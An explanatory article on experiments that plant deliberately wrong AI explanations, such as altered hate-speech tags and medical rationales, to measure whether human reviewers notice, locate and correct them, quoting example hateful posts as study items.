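# Testing whether human reviewers notice and correct wrong AI explanations by injecting errors on purpose

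## What does a study with injected wrong explanations test?

Many AI systems give a reason with their answers. A content filter highlights words in a post, a medical system adds a sentence about a shadow on an X-ray, and a chatbot prints its steps. Here, a rationale is the explanation shown with an answer, and a reviewer is the person who checks the answer, the rationale or both, such as a moderator, an annotator, a clinician or a volunteer in an experiment. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of some AI systems, which assumes that reviewers can tell good output from bad. To test this, some researchers mix deliberately wrong rationales with correct ones, show them to reviewers, and record what the reviewers do.

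Suppose that a system flags the post "immigrants are parasites" as hate speech. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) showed professional moderators a tagging scheme in which a correct rationale tags "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. If a researcher tags "parasites" as the target, the rationale contains a hallucinated span, meaning words marked as evidence that do not play the role they are tagged with. If the researcher deletes the label "protected characteristic", the rationale has a dropped tag and no longer connects the insult to a rule about hate speech. Either change is an injected error, a flaw whose place and type the researchers know because they put it there. The verdict is still correct, but the rationale for it is now faulty. A study also needs clean items, whose rationales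 stay correct, because a reviewer who complained about every rationale would catch every injected error.

The form of a rationale limits how it can be wrong. The simplest form is a generic rule, a standard policy paragraph printed under every post of a given kind. It makes no claim about particular words, so the obvious way to corrupt it is to attach the wrong rule. If the rationale is a set of highlighted or tagged words, each one can be wrong separately, and a reviewer can check each against the post. For images, many systems use a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the regions that supposedly mattered, which can be wrong only by marking the wrong regions. Free text can combine a true observation with an invented one, and in a chain of reasoning steps an early mistake can invalidate every later step.

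### Why researchers plant errors

When researchers inject errors, they fix the total in advance. Natural errors would be more lifelike, but nobody has a complete list of them. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 readers a published paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to look for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The researchers knew of 37 after long study of the paper, and the readers found two more. When their own manuscript went through peer review, the researchers had to drop most of one category of problem from the count because it did not strictly fit their definition. They also could not agree on which discrepancies were serious. They found that readers missed 95.3 percent of the discrepancies, but the total used to calculate that figure changed during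 their work.

Planting errors also lets researchers balance the kinds of error. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues studied people who identified birds with the help of an AI. The AI had misnamed the bird in only 255 of the 1,864 test pictures they considered, so a random draw would have contained few wrong answers. They instead picked pictures by hand so that each participant saw equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong answer with right or wrong explanation. The model itself had produced the wrong explanations. Several researchers sorted them and dropped the cases they could not agree on.

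Choosing natural errors in this way keeps them realistic but ties each error to a particular picture. If the model tends to give wrong explanations for birds that are hard to see, researchers can't tell whether the explanation or the picture caused participants' mistakes. Editing the explanations avoids this problem, because researchers can randomly assign reviewers to see the same item with either good or bad reasons.

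Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, went further in controlling the experiment. They simulated both the time series data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each curve decided its class. They then randomly assigned 200 people to heatmaps that overlapped that part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. A difference between the groups could come only from the overlap or from chance. The drawback was that the task was artificial, though they chose it so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of the subject.

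### Four combinations of answer and rationale

An AI's answer and its explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI's suggestions. The table below lists their names for the four combinations.

| | Rationale right | Rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | *Convincing*: accept the answer and leave the rationale alone | *Confusing*: accept the answer, but flag or repair the rationale |
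| **Answer wrong** | *Misleading*: reject the answer, even though the stated reasons hold up | *Revealing*: reject the answer, with the faulty rationale as a clue |

Their study has an example of each. Participants were highly accurate when the AI correctly suggested pneumonia and explained it well. When it correctly found aspiration (material inhaled into the lungs) but explained it badly, they did worse than with no explanation. A good explanation led them to agree with a wrong suggestion of bleeding in the lungs, while a poor one helped them see that a suggestion of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) was wrong. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the median to separate good explanations from poor ones, so a poor explanation need not have been plainly false.

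A rationale can be right even when the answer it supports is wrong. Suppose a filter flags the post "Calling immigrants parasites is vile" as hate speech. Its tags may be accurate, since the post mentions a protected group and contains a dehumanising comparison, but the verdict is wrong because the writer condemns the comparison. Studies differ over what makes such a rationale right. Kayser and colleagues asked whether the explanation was clinically true, while Morrison and colleagues asked whether it fitted the species that the AI had named. In the second study, an accurate description of a goldfinch counted as correct even if the picture showed a different bird. A reviewer who compared the description with the picture might fairly have called it wrong.

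Most studies of AI advice leave out the confusing cell, in which a right answer comes with a wrong explanation. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) sorted earlier work into the same four cells. They listed ten studies of right advice with right explanations, ten of wrong advice with right explanations, four in which both were wrong, and three of right advice with wrong explanations. Their list was not exhaustive, but Baer and colleagues (2026) could still name only three experiments that had directly manipulated whether explanations were correct, and all three treated explanations as either right or wrong, with no degrees between.

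One likely reason for the gap is that researchers usually score only the final decision. In the confusing cell, a reviewer who approves the answer without reading the rationale gets full marks, so the cell is useless unless the study asks about the rationale separately. It is then very useful, because the rationale is the only thing wrong with the item and a reviewer's objection is unlikely to be about the answer.

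A correct answer with a wrong explanation also matters in practice. Spitzer and colleagues imagine a student who prepares for an art history exam with an AI assistant. The assistant identifies every architectural style correctly but gives the wrong reasons, and the student learns those reasons and fails the exam.

### Words for the rationale and words for the reviewer

"Right" and "wrong" in the table refer to correctness, which is whether a rationale is true of the input. The tag "dehumanising comparison" on "are parasites" is correct because those words make such a comparison. Plausibility is whether a rationale convinces a reader. One explanation in the bird study described a Cerulean Warbler as a small bird with a white belly and a grey head. Morrison and colleagues classed it as incorrect, but it would sound reasonable to anyone who did not know the species. Faithfulness is whether a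 rationale matches what led the model to its answer. A filter that flags every post containing "parasites", including posts about tapeworms, might tag "immigrants" as a protected characteristic. That tag would be correct and plausible but not faithful, because the word "immigrants" played no part in the filter's decision.

Researchers use these terms differently. Kayser and colleagues distinguish the three, whereas Baer and colleagues use "correctness" to mean faithfulness, as is common in explainable AI research. Baer and colleagues could vary faithfulness because they had built the classifier and knew its rule. When researchers instead edit a tag by hand, they change whether the rationale is true of the post, and the edited version is no longer the model's own account. Such a study can test whether reviewers spot a false rationale that looks plausible, but not whether they would spot an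 unfaithful one, which limits what its results can show about trust.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system. A clinician who ticks "I would use this tool in my practice" expresses trust. Reliance is the act of following the system's output. The same clinician relies on the AI when entering its diagnosis in the record. People can have either without the other. A moderator who doesn't trust an AI filter, for example, may still accept its decisions to keep up with the queue.

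Whether relying on an AI is good or bad depends on whether the AI was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on written explanations in which participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They followed it more often overall when given explanations, but much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy barely changed.

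Calibration is how closely a reviewer's trust in the AI matches how often the AI is right, or how closely their confidence in their own judgments matches how often those are right. Kayser and colleagues set their AI to be right in 70 percent of cases, so a clinician who expected about seven correct suggestions in ten would be well calibrated, and one who expected nine would trust it too much. But a well-calibrated reviewer can still be a poor checker. A clinician who gave every suggestion a 70 percent chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated on average but unable to tell which ones to reject.

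### Noticing, locating, correcting, deciding

A reviewer can respond to a faulty rationale in four ways. In the earlier hate speech example, the rationale is missing the label "protected characteristic". The reviewer may notice that something is wrong and press a button to flag the item. The reviewer may also locate the fault by pointing to "immigrants" as the word that lacks a label, or correct the rationale by adding the label. Finally, the reviewer may change the decision and rule that the post is acceptable, which would be a mistake here because the original verdict was correct.

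Reviewers often do some of these acts without the others. A radiologist may see that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of the lung without being able to say what it should highlight, and so notice and locate the error but not correct it. A moderator may reject a wrong verdict after reading only the post, without looking at the tags. Reviewers can also undercorrect, leaving a wrong AI suggestion as it is, or overcorrect, changing one that was right. Researchers therefore need a separate score for each act. The basic measures of noticing are the hit rate (the share of injected errors that reviewers flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean items that they wrongly flag).

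A study's instructions determine which of these acts it can record. Morrison and colleagues had participants name each bird before and after seeing the AI's answer and explanation, which captures changes of decision. Calabrese and colleagues told moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, so the moderators' verdicts do not show who noticed a wrong tag, although some did notice and complained. People's actions can also differ from their accounts of them. In the time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

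### Planted errors in medical peer review

Medical journals tested reviewers with planted errors long before anyone did the same with AI rationales. In a trial published in *JAMA*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a weekly medical journal had already accepted and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of that journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper, some had to sign their reports, and one group did not know it was in a study. None of these differences significantly affected detection. Reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, with a range of zero to five according to an earlier summary of the trial in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

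A larger trial at the *BMJ* tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers and sent the papers to reviewers several months apart. Two researchers, who did not know which reviewers had received training, counted the major errors identified in each report, and their counts agreed closely. After a day's workshop or a self-taught course, reviewers found about three of the nine major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group, but six months later the advantage was no longer clear. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed 607 reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect...?* and found that they caught an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers. The reviewers most often caught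 biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the rest. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded in a later review that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

These counts measure what reviewers wrote down, which may be less than what they saw. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled that she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wished, but they never asked. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of their reviewers had likewise stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. They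 also learned that other reviewers had traced the manuscripts to the published originals, realised the text had been altered, and looked harder for errors.

Both trials also gave reviewers only manuscripts with planted errors, so the results show how many of those errors reviewers caught but not how often they objected to sound work. A reviewer who objected to everything would have scored best. Planting a single error in each faulty rationale gives reviewers less reason to stop early, and including rationales without errors reveals which reviewers object to everything.

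## How were tags invented and deleted in a study of professional moderators?

Calabrese and colleagues, whose study included the "immigrants are parasites" example, wanted to know whether explanations help professional moderators decide faster. They planted errors because a system that was never wrong would have been unrealistic. They recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, none of them new hires and all with experience reviewing abusive posts. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting, moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers called a generic explanation. In the third, they saw the post with coloured tags on the words that mattered, which the researchers called a structured explanation.

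The moderators judged only whether each post violated the policy, and the researchers recorded how long each answer took. The order of the settings varied between moderators. The researchers also rotated three blocks of 800 posts among the settings, so no moderator saw the same post twice and the easier posts weren't always in the same setting.

### From tags to a verdict

The posts came from PLEAD, a dataset introduced in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022). To build it, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata divided a hate speech policy into rules, and each rule into the parts that a post must contain to break it. The rule on dehumanisation, for example, requires a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. Crowdworkers then marked the words in each post that supplied these parts. Each annotated post forms a small tree, with the rule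 at the root, branches labelled with the parts, and words from the post as the leaves. One phrase can carry two labels, and the tree leaves out words that don't affect the verdict.

The tags determine the verdict by a fixed rule. A post violates the policy if it contains every part of at least one rule and no negative stance, meaning words that reject the hateful message. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a dehumanising comparison, but a profession is not a protected characteristic, so the post is one tag short of a violation. Most of the acceptable posts in PLEAD either fall just short in this way or quote hate speech to reject it, because their writers were trying to fool a hate speech classifier.

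Such trees make it easy to plant errors, because adding or removing one tag can make an acceptable post look like a violation, and researchers can work out beforehand whether it will.

Calabrese, Ross and Lapata had also trained a model to produce these trees, so the Snapchat study could have used its output. The model's best production F1 was 52.96 percent. To compute this score, researchers split the model's tree and the human tree into pieces, each made up of a label and whatever hangs from it, and count the matches. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's pieces that match and R is the share of the human pieces that the model found. Calabrese and colleagues took the score to mean that the model's explanations would be wrong about half the time. They argued that so many errors would have prevented them from measuring how useful correct explanations are, so they used the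 human annotations, known as gold explanations, and deliberately added errors to some of them.

F1 measures how closely the model's trees matched the human ones, so a score of 53 percent does not mean that half the explanations were wrong. The model reproduced the complete human tree for only about 14 percent of posts, but people also differ over where a phrase begins or which insult to mark. When the researchers scored one crowdworker's trees for acceptable posts against those of the others, the production F1 was only 61.52 percent. Later models came closer to the human trees. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on PLEAD scored 69.93 percent on posts from the same dataset, but only 22.95 percent on posts that combined groups and insults in new ways. The latter score rose to 44.98 percent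 when synthetic posts replaced three quarters of the training data.

The gold explanations were imperfect. An expert checked half of them and approved between 91 and 99 percent of the tags in hateful posts, depending on the label and the rule. Annotators also marked only one opinion per post, so the tree for a post with both a threat and an insult may leave one out. A careful moderator could therefore have found a real fault in an item that the researchers counted as correct.

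### Planting the errors

Before changing any tags, the researchers had to reconcile the PLEAD policy with social media platforms' rules. Under PLEAD, a threat against an unprotected group is not hate speech, but platforms forbid threats and harassment against anyone. The researchers therefore reviewed the posts labelled acceptable that contained threats or derogatory expressions, and relabelled those aimed at people as violations.

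Each block of 800 posts contained 80 acceptable posts, whose tags had to be wrong for the system to flag them. The researchers either invented a tagged span that supplied the missing part of a rule or deleted the negative stance tag. One acceptable post reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". Its original tree tags "Women" as the target and as a protected characteristic, "are scum" as a dehumanising comparison, and "Shut up" as a negative stance. Without that last tag, the tree describes a violation. PLEAD contains only 40 negative stance tags, and the three blocks needed 240 acceptable posts, so the researchers must have used invented spans for most of them.

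Another 80 posts in each block were real violations with wrong tags. The researchers deleted one tag and invented another, so that the tags still indicated a violation. They did this because, if wrong tags had appeared only on acceptable posts, moderators could have learned to answer "no violation" whenever the tags looked odd.

The researchers also worried that silly errors would lead moderators to ignore the explanations altogether. A program therefore chose only noun phrases when it invented a target and only verb phrases when it invented a threat. The researchers then reviewed and edited the altered explanations by hand.

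One of the altered violations is a post by someone who plans to see the world with "my trans boyfriend" but to avoid Muslim countries because they are "full of terrorists". The original annotation tags "muslim" as a protected characteristic and "terrorists" as both the target and a dehumanising comparison. The altered version removes the tag from "muslim", tags "my trans boyfriend" as both the target and the protected characteristic, and leaves "terrorists" tagged only as the dehumanising comparison.

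All three parts of the dehumanisation rule are still present, so the tags still support the verdict. The verdict is still correct, because the post attacks Muslims. But according to the explanation, the writer is comparing their own boyfriend to terrorists.

A moderator could not easily spot this error from the tags alone, because "my trans boyfriend" does refer to a person and mention a protected characteristic. Only the claim that he is the target is false. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata found the same kind of mistake when they examined their model's trees for 50 posts. The model often linked an insult to the wrong group if the post mentioned more than one. It also made mistakes that could not be reproduced by moving tags around. In a post about keeping foxes out, it gave the target as "apes", a word that did not appear in the post.

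### Where the errors fall among the four combinations

The simulated system flagged every post as a violation, so it was right about nine posts in ten. The table shows the make-up of each block when shown with tags, using Kayser and colleagues' names for the four combinations of answer and rationale.

| Posts per block | Correct verdict | Tags | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Violation | As annotated | Convincing |
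| 80 | Violation | One span dropped and another invented | Confusing |
| 80 | No violation | A span invented or a negative stance deleted | Revealing |

The post about the trans boyfriend is a confusing item, and an acceptable post with an invented span is a revealing one.

An item with a deleted negative stance is harder to classify. In the post that ends in "Shut up", every remaining tag is true, so a reviewer who checked only those tags might call the item misleading, meaning it has a wrong answer and a right explanation. But a correct explanation would have to include the words that reject the insult, so the item fits better under revealing. A reviewer can find the fault only by noticing that a tag is missing.

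Apart from these borderline posts, the design had no misleading items, and correct tags always came with a correct verdict. A moderator who could recognise every wrong explanation would have immediately known the answer for 640 posts. Half of the other 160 were violations. The wrong tags on real violations therefore made the shortcut less useful, but noticing errors still helped.

Many of these errors would not have been visible in a generic explanation. For example, the post about the trans boyfriend breaks the dehumanisation rule under both the original and the altered tags, so a moderator who saw only the text of the rule would have seen no error.

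### Faster decisions and unchanged accuracy

With tags, moderators decided 1.34 ± 0.32 seconds faster per post, which is 7.4 percent of the 18.14-second average. Printing the policy rule made no measurable difference (0.02 ± 0.32 seconds).

These estimates allow for the length of the post and for each moderator's usual pace, which without explanations ranged from 6.58 to 45.03 seconds per post. The researchers used a model of the form

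time = a + b × setting + c × length + u,

where *setting* is 1 if the moderator saw an explanation and 0 if not, and *u* is a separate adjustment for each moderator. The estimate of *b* for tagged posts was −1.34 seconds. A model without the *setting* term fitted the data significantly worse (p < .001).

Results varied more between individual moderators. With tags, nine became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. Practice seems to explain much of the difference, judging by Calabrese and colleagues' breakdown of the results by order. All seven moderators who saw the tagged posts last became faster, and none of the nine who saw them second changed significantly. The three who slowed down had all seen them first. About half the moderators later said that the posts differed from their usual work, for example in slang and topics, so whichever setting came first probably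 took extra time. The average gain is more reliable than the individual results. Nine moderators started with the tagged posts and only seven finished with them, so practice should have slightly reduced the average gain.

Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. The same was true when the researchers checked the acceptable posts and the violations with wrong explanations separately. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73.13 and 92.13 percent. These scores are hard to interpret because answering "violation" every time would have scored 90 percent. The answer key also came largely from crowdworkers' annotations, whereas platforms treat their professional moderators' decisions as the standard.

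In a survey after the experiment, 84 percent of the moderators preferred the tags. Sixty percent said they had used the tags consistently, 32 percent had looked at them when in doubt, and 8 percent had ignored them. Only 8 percent had used the printed rules consistently, while 80 percent had turned to them when in doubt. Some moderators criticised the accuracy of the tags, and others said they sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the context of the highlighted words.

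### What unchanged accuracy can mean

The moderators were told to judge only the post and had no way to report or edit a wrong tag, so the results don't establish that they noticed the wrong tags and made allowance for them.

When a violating post had wrong tags, "violation" was the natural answer whether moderators spotted the error, believed the tags or never looked at them, so accuracy on these posts doesn't show how many errors they noticed. Accuracy could fall only if strange tags made moderators doubt a correct verdict, and the result suggests that this did not happen often.

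The acceptable posts are better evidence because their tags supported the wrong answer. A moderator who relied on the tags would have called "Women like me are scum? Shut up" a violation, and accuracy would have dropped below its level without explanations. The 25 moderators made 2,000 judgments of such posts in each setting. If those judgments were pooled and independent, a drop of about three percentage points would have been significant. Judgments by the same person or about the same post are not fully independent, so a somewhat larger drop could have gone undetected. Even so, it is unlikely that most moderators simply followed the tags.

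The result still has at least two possible explanations. Moderators may have noticed the false or missing tag and overruled it, or they may have read the post and decided without the tags. The time saved and the survey answers make it implausible that everyone ignored the tags. But moderators could have used the tags to find the important words quickly and then judged those words for themselves. In that case, a tag with the wrong label would do little harm even if nobody recognised it as wrong.

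Separate times for the faulty items might have helped decide between these explanations. If moderators had slowed down when a tag was wrong, that would have suggested they had noticed something. But the published estimate averages over all tagged posts, most of which had correct tags.

In a pilot to check the interface, one moderator judged the same 100 posts in all three settings and scored 93 percent each time. The researchers took this as a sign that the tags had not confused the moderator into judging the explanations. But by the second and third rounds the moderator had already seen the posts and may have remembered the earlier answers, so the pilot doesn't settle the question either.

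### Random tags as a comparison

The Snapchat study also does not show why the tags saved time. Moderators may have learned what they needed from correct labels, or any coloured words might have drawn their eyes to a useful part of the post. To find out, researchers can compare real tags with similar-looking highlights on random words.

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated tags with random highlights in a study of 100 people, and also included posts with no highlights. They called the participants moderators but recruited them through Clickworker, a crowdwork platform. Some participants saw intent tags, which mark words as a threat or as derogation, for example. Others saw group tags, which mark mentions of social groups. Each participant judged about 63 posts from a collection that includes both open and implied hate speech. The researchers used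 only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random version of intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random version of group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |

Real intent tags raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over plain posts, while random tags left it almost unchanged, so colour alone can't explain the gain. The researchers reported a significant overall test across all the settings, but no tests of individual pairs. The gap between 79 and 66 percent is large, but the one-point gap between random tags and no tags could easily be chance.

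The gain in accuracy may not come from the explanation alone. A "threat" tag gives a reason but also suggests that the post is hateful, and random highlighting removes both. But participants did more than copy the AI, since its classifier was right on only 70 percent of the posts. They also had more room to improve than the professionals at Snapchat, who knew their policy well.

Participants were slower with any kind of highlight than with none, the opposite of the pattern at Snapchat. They may have spent part of the extra time rating how helpful the highlights were, which people who saw plain posts did not have to do. Participants took about five seconds longer with random highlights than with real ones, perhaps because they were trying to make sense of them.

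Carvallo and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's confidence score and others a random number. Participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.08 and 3.12 out of 5, but rated random highlights far below real ones. Reviewers can compare a highlighted word with the post around it, but they have little to compare a confidence score with.

Random highlights are somewhat informative, because some land on important words by luck. To measure how informative they are, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, highlighted four random words in tweets that averaged 14 or 15 words, then gave only those four words to the classifier. Its output matched its output for the full tweet 72 to 77 percent of the time, while guessing would have matched about half the time. With the four words that had most affected the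 classifier's output, the match rate was 97 to 100 percent.

The amount of highlighting can also distort the comparison, since readers are likely to judge a text more accurately when they can see more of its words. To control for this, *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) used random spans that matched the model's rationales in word count and number of spans.

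With these precautions, random tags can show how much correct tags contribute, unlike the errors planted at Snapchat, which left much of each explanation intact. In the post about Muslim countries, "terrorists" kept its correct label as a dehumanising comparison after the target had moved. If a moderator does equally well with the altered tags, the remaining correct tag may be the reason.

Random tags are a poor test of whether reviewers can catch a convincing mistake. Participants can easily dismiss a highlighted "and" or "the", so their steady accuracy with random words does not show that they would resist a plausible false target. Random words also support no particular verdict, whereas an invented span in an acceptable post completes a rule and so supports a specific wrong verdict. And when most of the highlighting is nonsense, a reviewer's objection is little evidence of which faults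 they can recognise. With a planted swap, researchers know which phrase lost its tag and which gained one, so they can ask the reviewer to point to either.

Neither study used both kinds of error on the same posts. If the Snapchat moderators had also judged posts with random tags, the researchers could have seen whether the 1.34 seconds depended on the tags being right. Carvallo and colleagues could have included explanations that named the wrong target, to test whether people who benefited from correct tags also checked them.

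## How are realistic wrong explanations made and checked?

The altered tags at Snapchat illustrate one way to obtain wrong rationales. Researchers can edit a correct rationale by a fixed rule, copy the mix of errors that a real model makes, tell a language model to make one specified change, or collect mistakes that a model made on its own. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 user studies of AI advice with very different sources of error, including planted misinformation, simulated advice and the uncontrolled mistakes of a working chatbot. The choice of source affects how precisely researchers know what is wrong with an item and how closely the item resembles what reviewers would see at work.

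### Three errors in one rationale

In an invented example, a filter flags the post "Somalis are rats, and the council keeps giving them flats" under a rule against dehumanising people because of a protected characteristic, and also tags the characteristic. The table shows the correct tags and three faulty versions, each of which differs from the correct tags by one edit.

| Version | "Somalis" | "are rats" | "the council" | Do the tags add up to a violation? |
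|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Target; protected characteristic (nationality) | Dehumanising comparison | – | Yes |
| Omission | Target | Dehumanising comparison | – | No |
| Hallucination | Target; protected characteristic (nationality) | Dehumanising comparison | Target | Yes |
| Contradiction | Target; protected characteristic (disability) | Dehumanising comparison | – | Yes |

Deleting the protected-characteristic tag from "Somalis" leaves tags that no longer describe a violation, although the filter still reports one. A reviewer who knows the rule can spot this mismatch without reading the post, so a flag doesn't show that they noticed "Somalis" should have been tagged. The researcher could instead pick a post with a second comparison, such as "Somalis are rats and vermin", and delete only the tag on "vermin". But one comparison is enough to break the rule, so a reviewer could fairly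 call the remaining tags complete.

The hallucination is a cleaner edit because it only adds a false label. Moving the target label from "Somalis" to "the council" would have created two errors, a dropped tag and a hallucinated span, and a reviewer who flagged the item might have noticed either one.

For the contradiction, the false label must plainly conflict with the post but still support the verdict. "Disability" meets both conditions because it is also a protected characteristic. "Religion" would be arguably correct, since most Somalis are Muslim, and "profession" would not support the verdict, since the rule does not protect it.

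A researcher could also leave the tags alone and edit the post. Changing "Somalis" to "Plumbers" would make the label "nationality" false. But the post would no longer break the rule, so the verdict would be wrong too, and an item meant to be confusing would become a revealing one.

### Editing by rule

In a rule-based edit, a program applies the same operation, such as deleting one label or replacing a value with another of the same type, to many items. Researchers then know exactly where each error is.

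*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing programs that look for errors in AI answers. Language models write these answers after consulting a tool, such as a calculator or a database. Ivanov and colleagues made each planted error with a single, well-defined edit to an item. They did not ask a model for a wrong answer, because the style would change along with the facts and the errors would be hard to locate.

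Ivanov and colleagues often created an error by editing the tool's output and leaving the answer as it was, so the answer shows no trace of editing. In one example, the answer gives the green value of a colour as 147, which was correct until a program changed the tool's figure to 72. Some edits changed scattered values, while others changed a whole group, such as every figure for Apple shares but none for Tesla. The researchers thought the grouped errors were closer to what happens when one part of a tool's output is faulty.

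The usual weakness of rule-based edits is that they don't account for meaning. The crudest rule replaces the answer to one question with the answer to another. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a detector that compared the meaning of answers and sources caught such swaps without a false alarm. On ChatGPT text with subtler errors, the same kind of detector wrongly flagged every correct answer. Researchers can catch crude errors by reviewing the edits by hand, as those at Snapchat did.

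### Copying a real model's errors

A second approach starts by counting the errors a real model makes. An early example is Greinacher and Horn (2018), *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency*. They wanted to know how accurate the automatic suggestions of DALPHI, a text annotation program, had to be to help people. The task was to mark the 310 names of people and organisations in 14 German news articles.

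The 66 participants had never annotated text. Each worked through four blocks, two with suggested tags and two without. Depending on the group, the suggestions were correct for 10, 50 or 90 percent of the names.

Greinacher and Horn simulated these suggestions, which let them set the three levels exactly. To make the errors realistic, they ran a trained tagger (a program that labels names) over the same articles and sorted its output by type. They then filled a lookup table with errors in the same proportions. The last column below shows their figures recalculated as shares of the errors alone.

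| Tagger's output | Share of output | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | 57.8% | – |
| Missed name | 29.8% | 71% |
| Right label, wrong boundaries | 7.8% | 18% |
| Wrong label, right boundaries | 3.1% | 7% |
| Tag on something that needed none | 1.5% | 4% |

Seven in ten errors were omissions, and 4 percent were unnecessary tags. If the researchers had planted the four types in equal numbers, unnecessary tags would have made up a quarter of the errors.

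Suggestions that were correct 10 percent of the time made no significant difference. When 50 or 90 percent of suggestions were correct, participants produced more correct and complete annotations in less time. In the 50 percent group, 87.6 percent of the annotations were correct, compared with 83.9 percent without help. Participants missed 36 percent fewer names, and the time per correct annotation fell from 8.2 to 6.5 seconds. Only the 90 percent level made the work feel less demanding, and no level made it feel less monotonous.

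Half of the names in the 50 percent group began with a missing or faulty tag, so participants must have corrected at least three quarters of those. Greinacher and Horn did not report which types of error participants corrected most often, although they suspected that people find it easier to remove a wrong tag than to notice a missing one. At all three accuracy levels, they used the same proportions of error types, taken from a tagger that was right 58 percent of the time. A tagger that was right only 10 percent of the time might fail in other ways.

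Matching the proportions of error types does not guarantee that each error looks natural. As a stricter test, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 chains of reasoning in which a model had made a mistake in multiplication, and checked whether its error-planting program had produced the same mistakes among about 100,000 wrong steps. The program had produced nearly all of them. Even so, training on the planted errors did not teach language models to correct their own errors, so results from well-matched planted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

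### Telling a language model to make one edit

Rules work better for altering labels and numbers than prose, so many researchers now use a language model with strict instructions to plant a false claim in a paragraph. For *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of faulty computer programs, the model had to insert exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types, leave comments and formatting unchanged, and report the bug's position. The prompts in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also require a log of the edit and a rating of how hard the error would be for a general reader to spot. Its errors include swapped names, omitted crucial facts, and reversed cause and effect.

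A language model can produce many fluent errors, but it may alter too much or write something that isn't false. Its errors also tend to follow patterns. *FRED* (2025), which planted errors in financial texts, treats systematic faults as inevitable. It used several models and varied the instructions so that the errors would not all share one model's style.

*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied how a rationale written by one language model affects another model's check of an answer. The question, evidence and proposed answer stayed the same across versions of the rationale. In some versions, a model swapped a key detail, for example by making Fiorello La Guardia the mayor of Chicago instead of New York. In others, it made the rationale point to a different answer. To control for the effect of rewriting itself, it also produced a paraphrase of each original rationale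 that was meant to keep its meaning.

The paraphrases were a control, since the checker might have reacted to new wording rather than to a false fact. In the main test, paraphrases changed its judgment of whether the evidence supported the answer in 1 to 4 percent of cases, while false rationales changed it in 34 to 55 percent. The same control would suit a study of human reviewers, where a model would also rewrite the clean items.

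Zhang and Wu then audited samples of their material. Of 48 corrupted rationales, 42 were valid. Of 50 paraphrases, which served as the clean versions, only 36 strictly kept the original meaning, and another seven had minor changes. The paraphrases therefore failed the audit more often than the corrupted rationales. In a study of reviewers, a bad paraphrase puts an unplanned error in an item labeled clean, and a reviewer who rightly objects to it is scored as raising a false alarm.

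Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, and filtered the edits in several stages:

1. A program picks out passages that could hold an error, such as equations and claims.
2. A language model writes a replacement for some of them and explains why each is wrong.
3. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap with another edit or break the formatting.
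4. A second language model removes edits that look like typing mistakes or are not errors, such as a changed number that is still within its permitted range.
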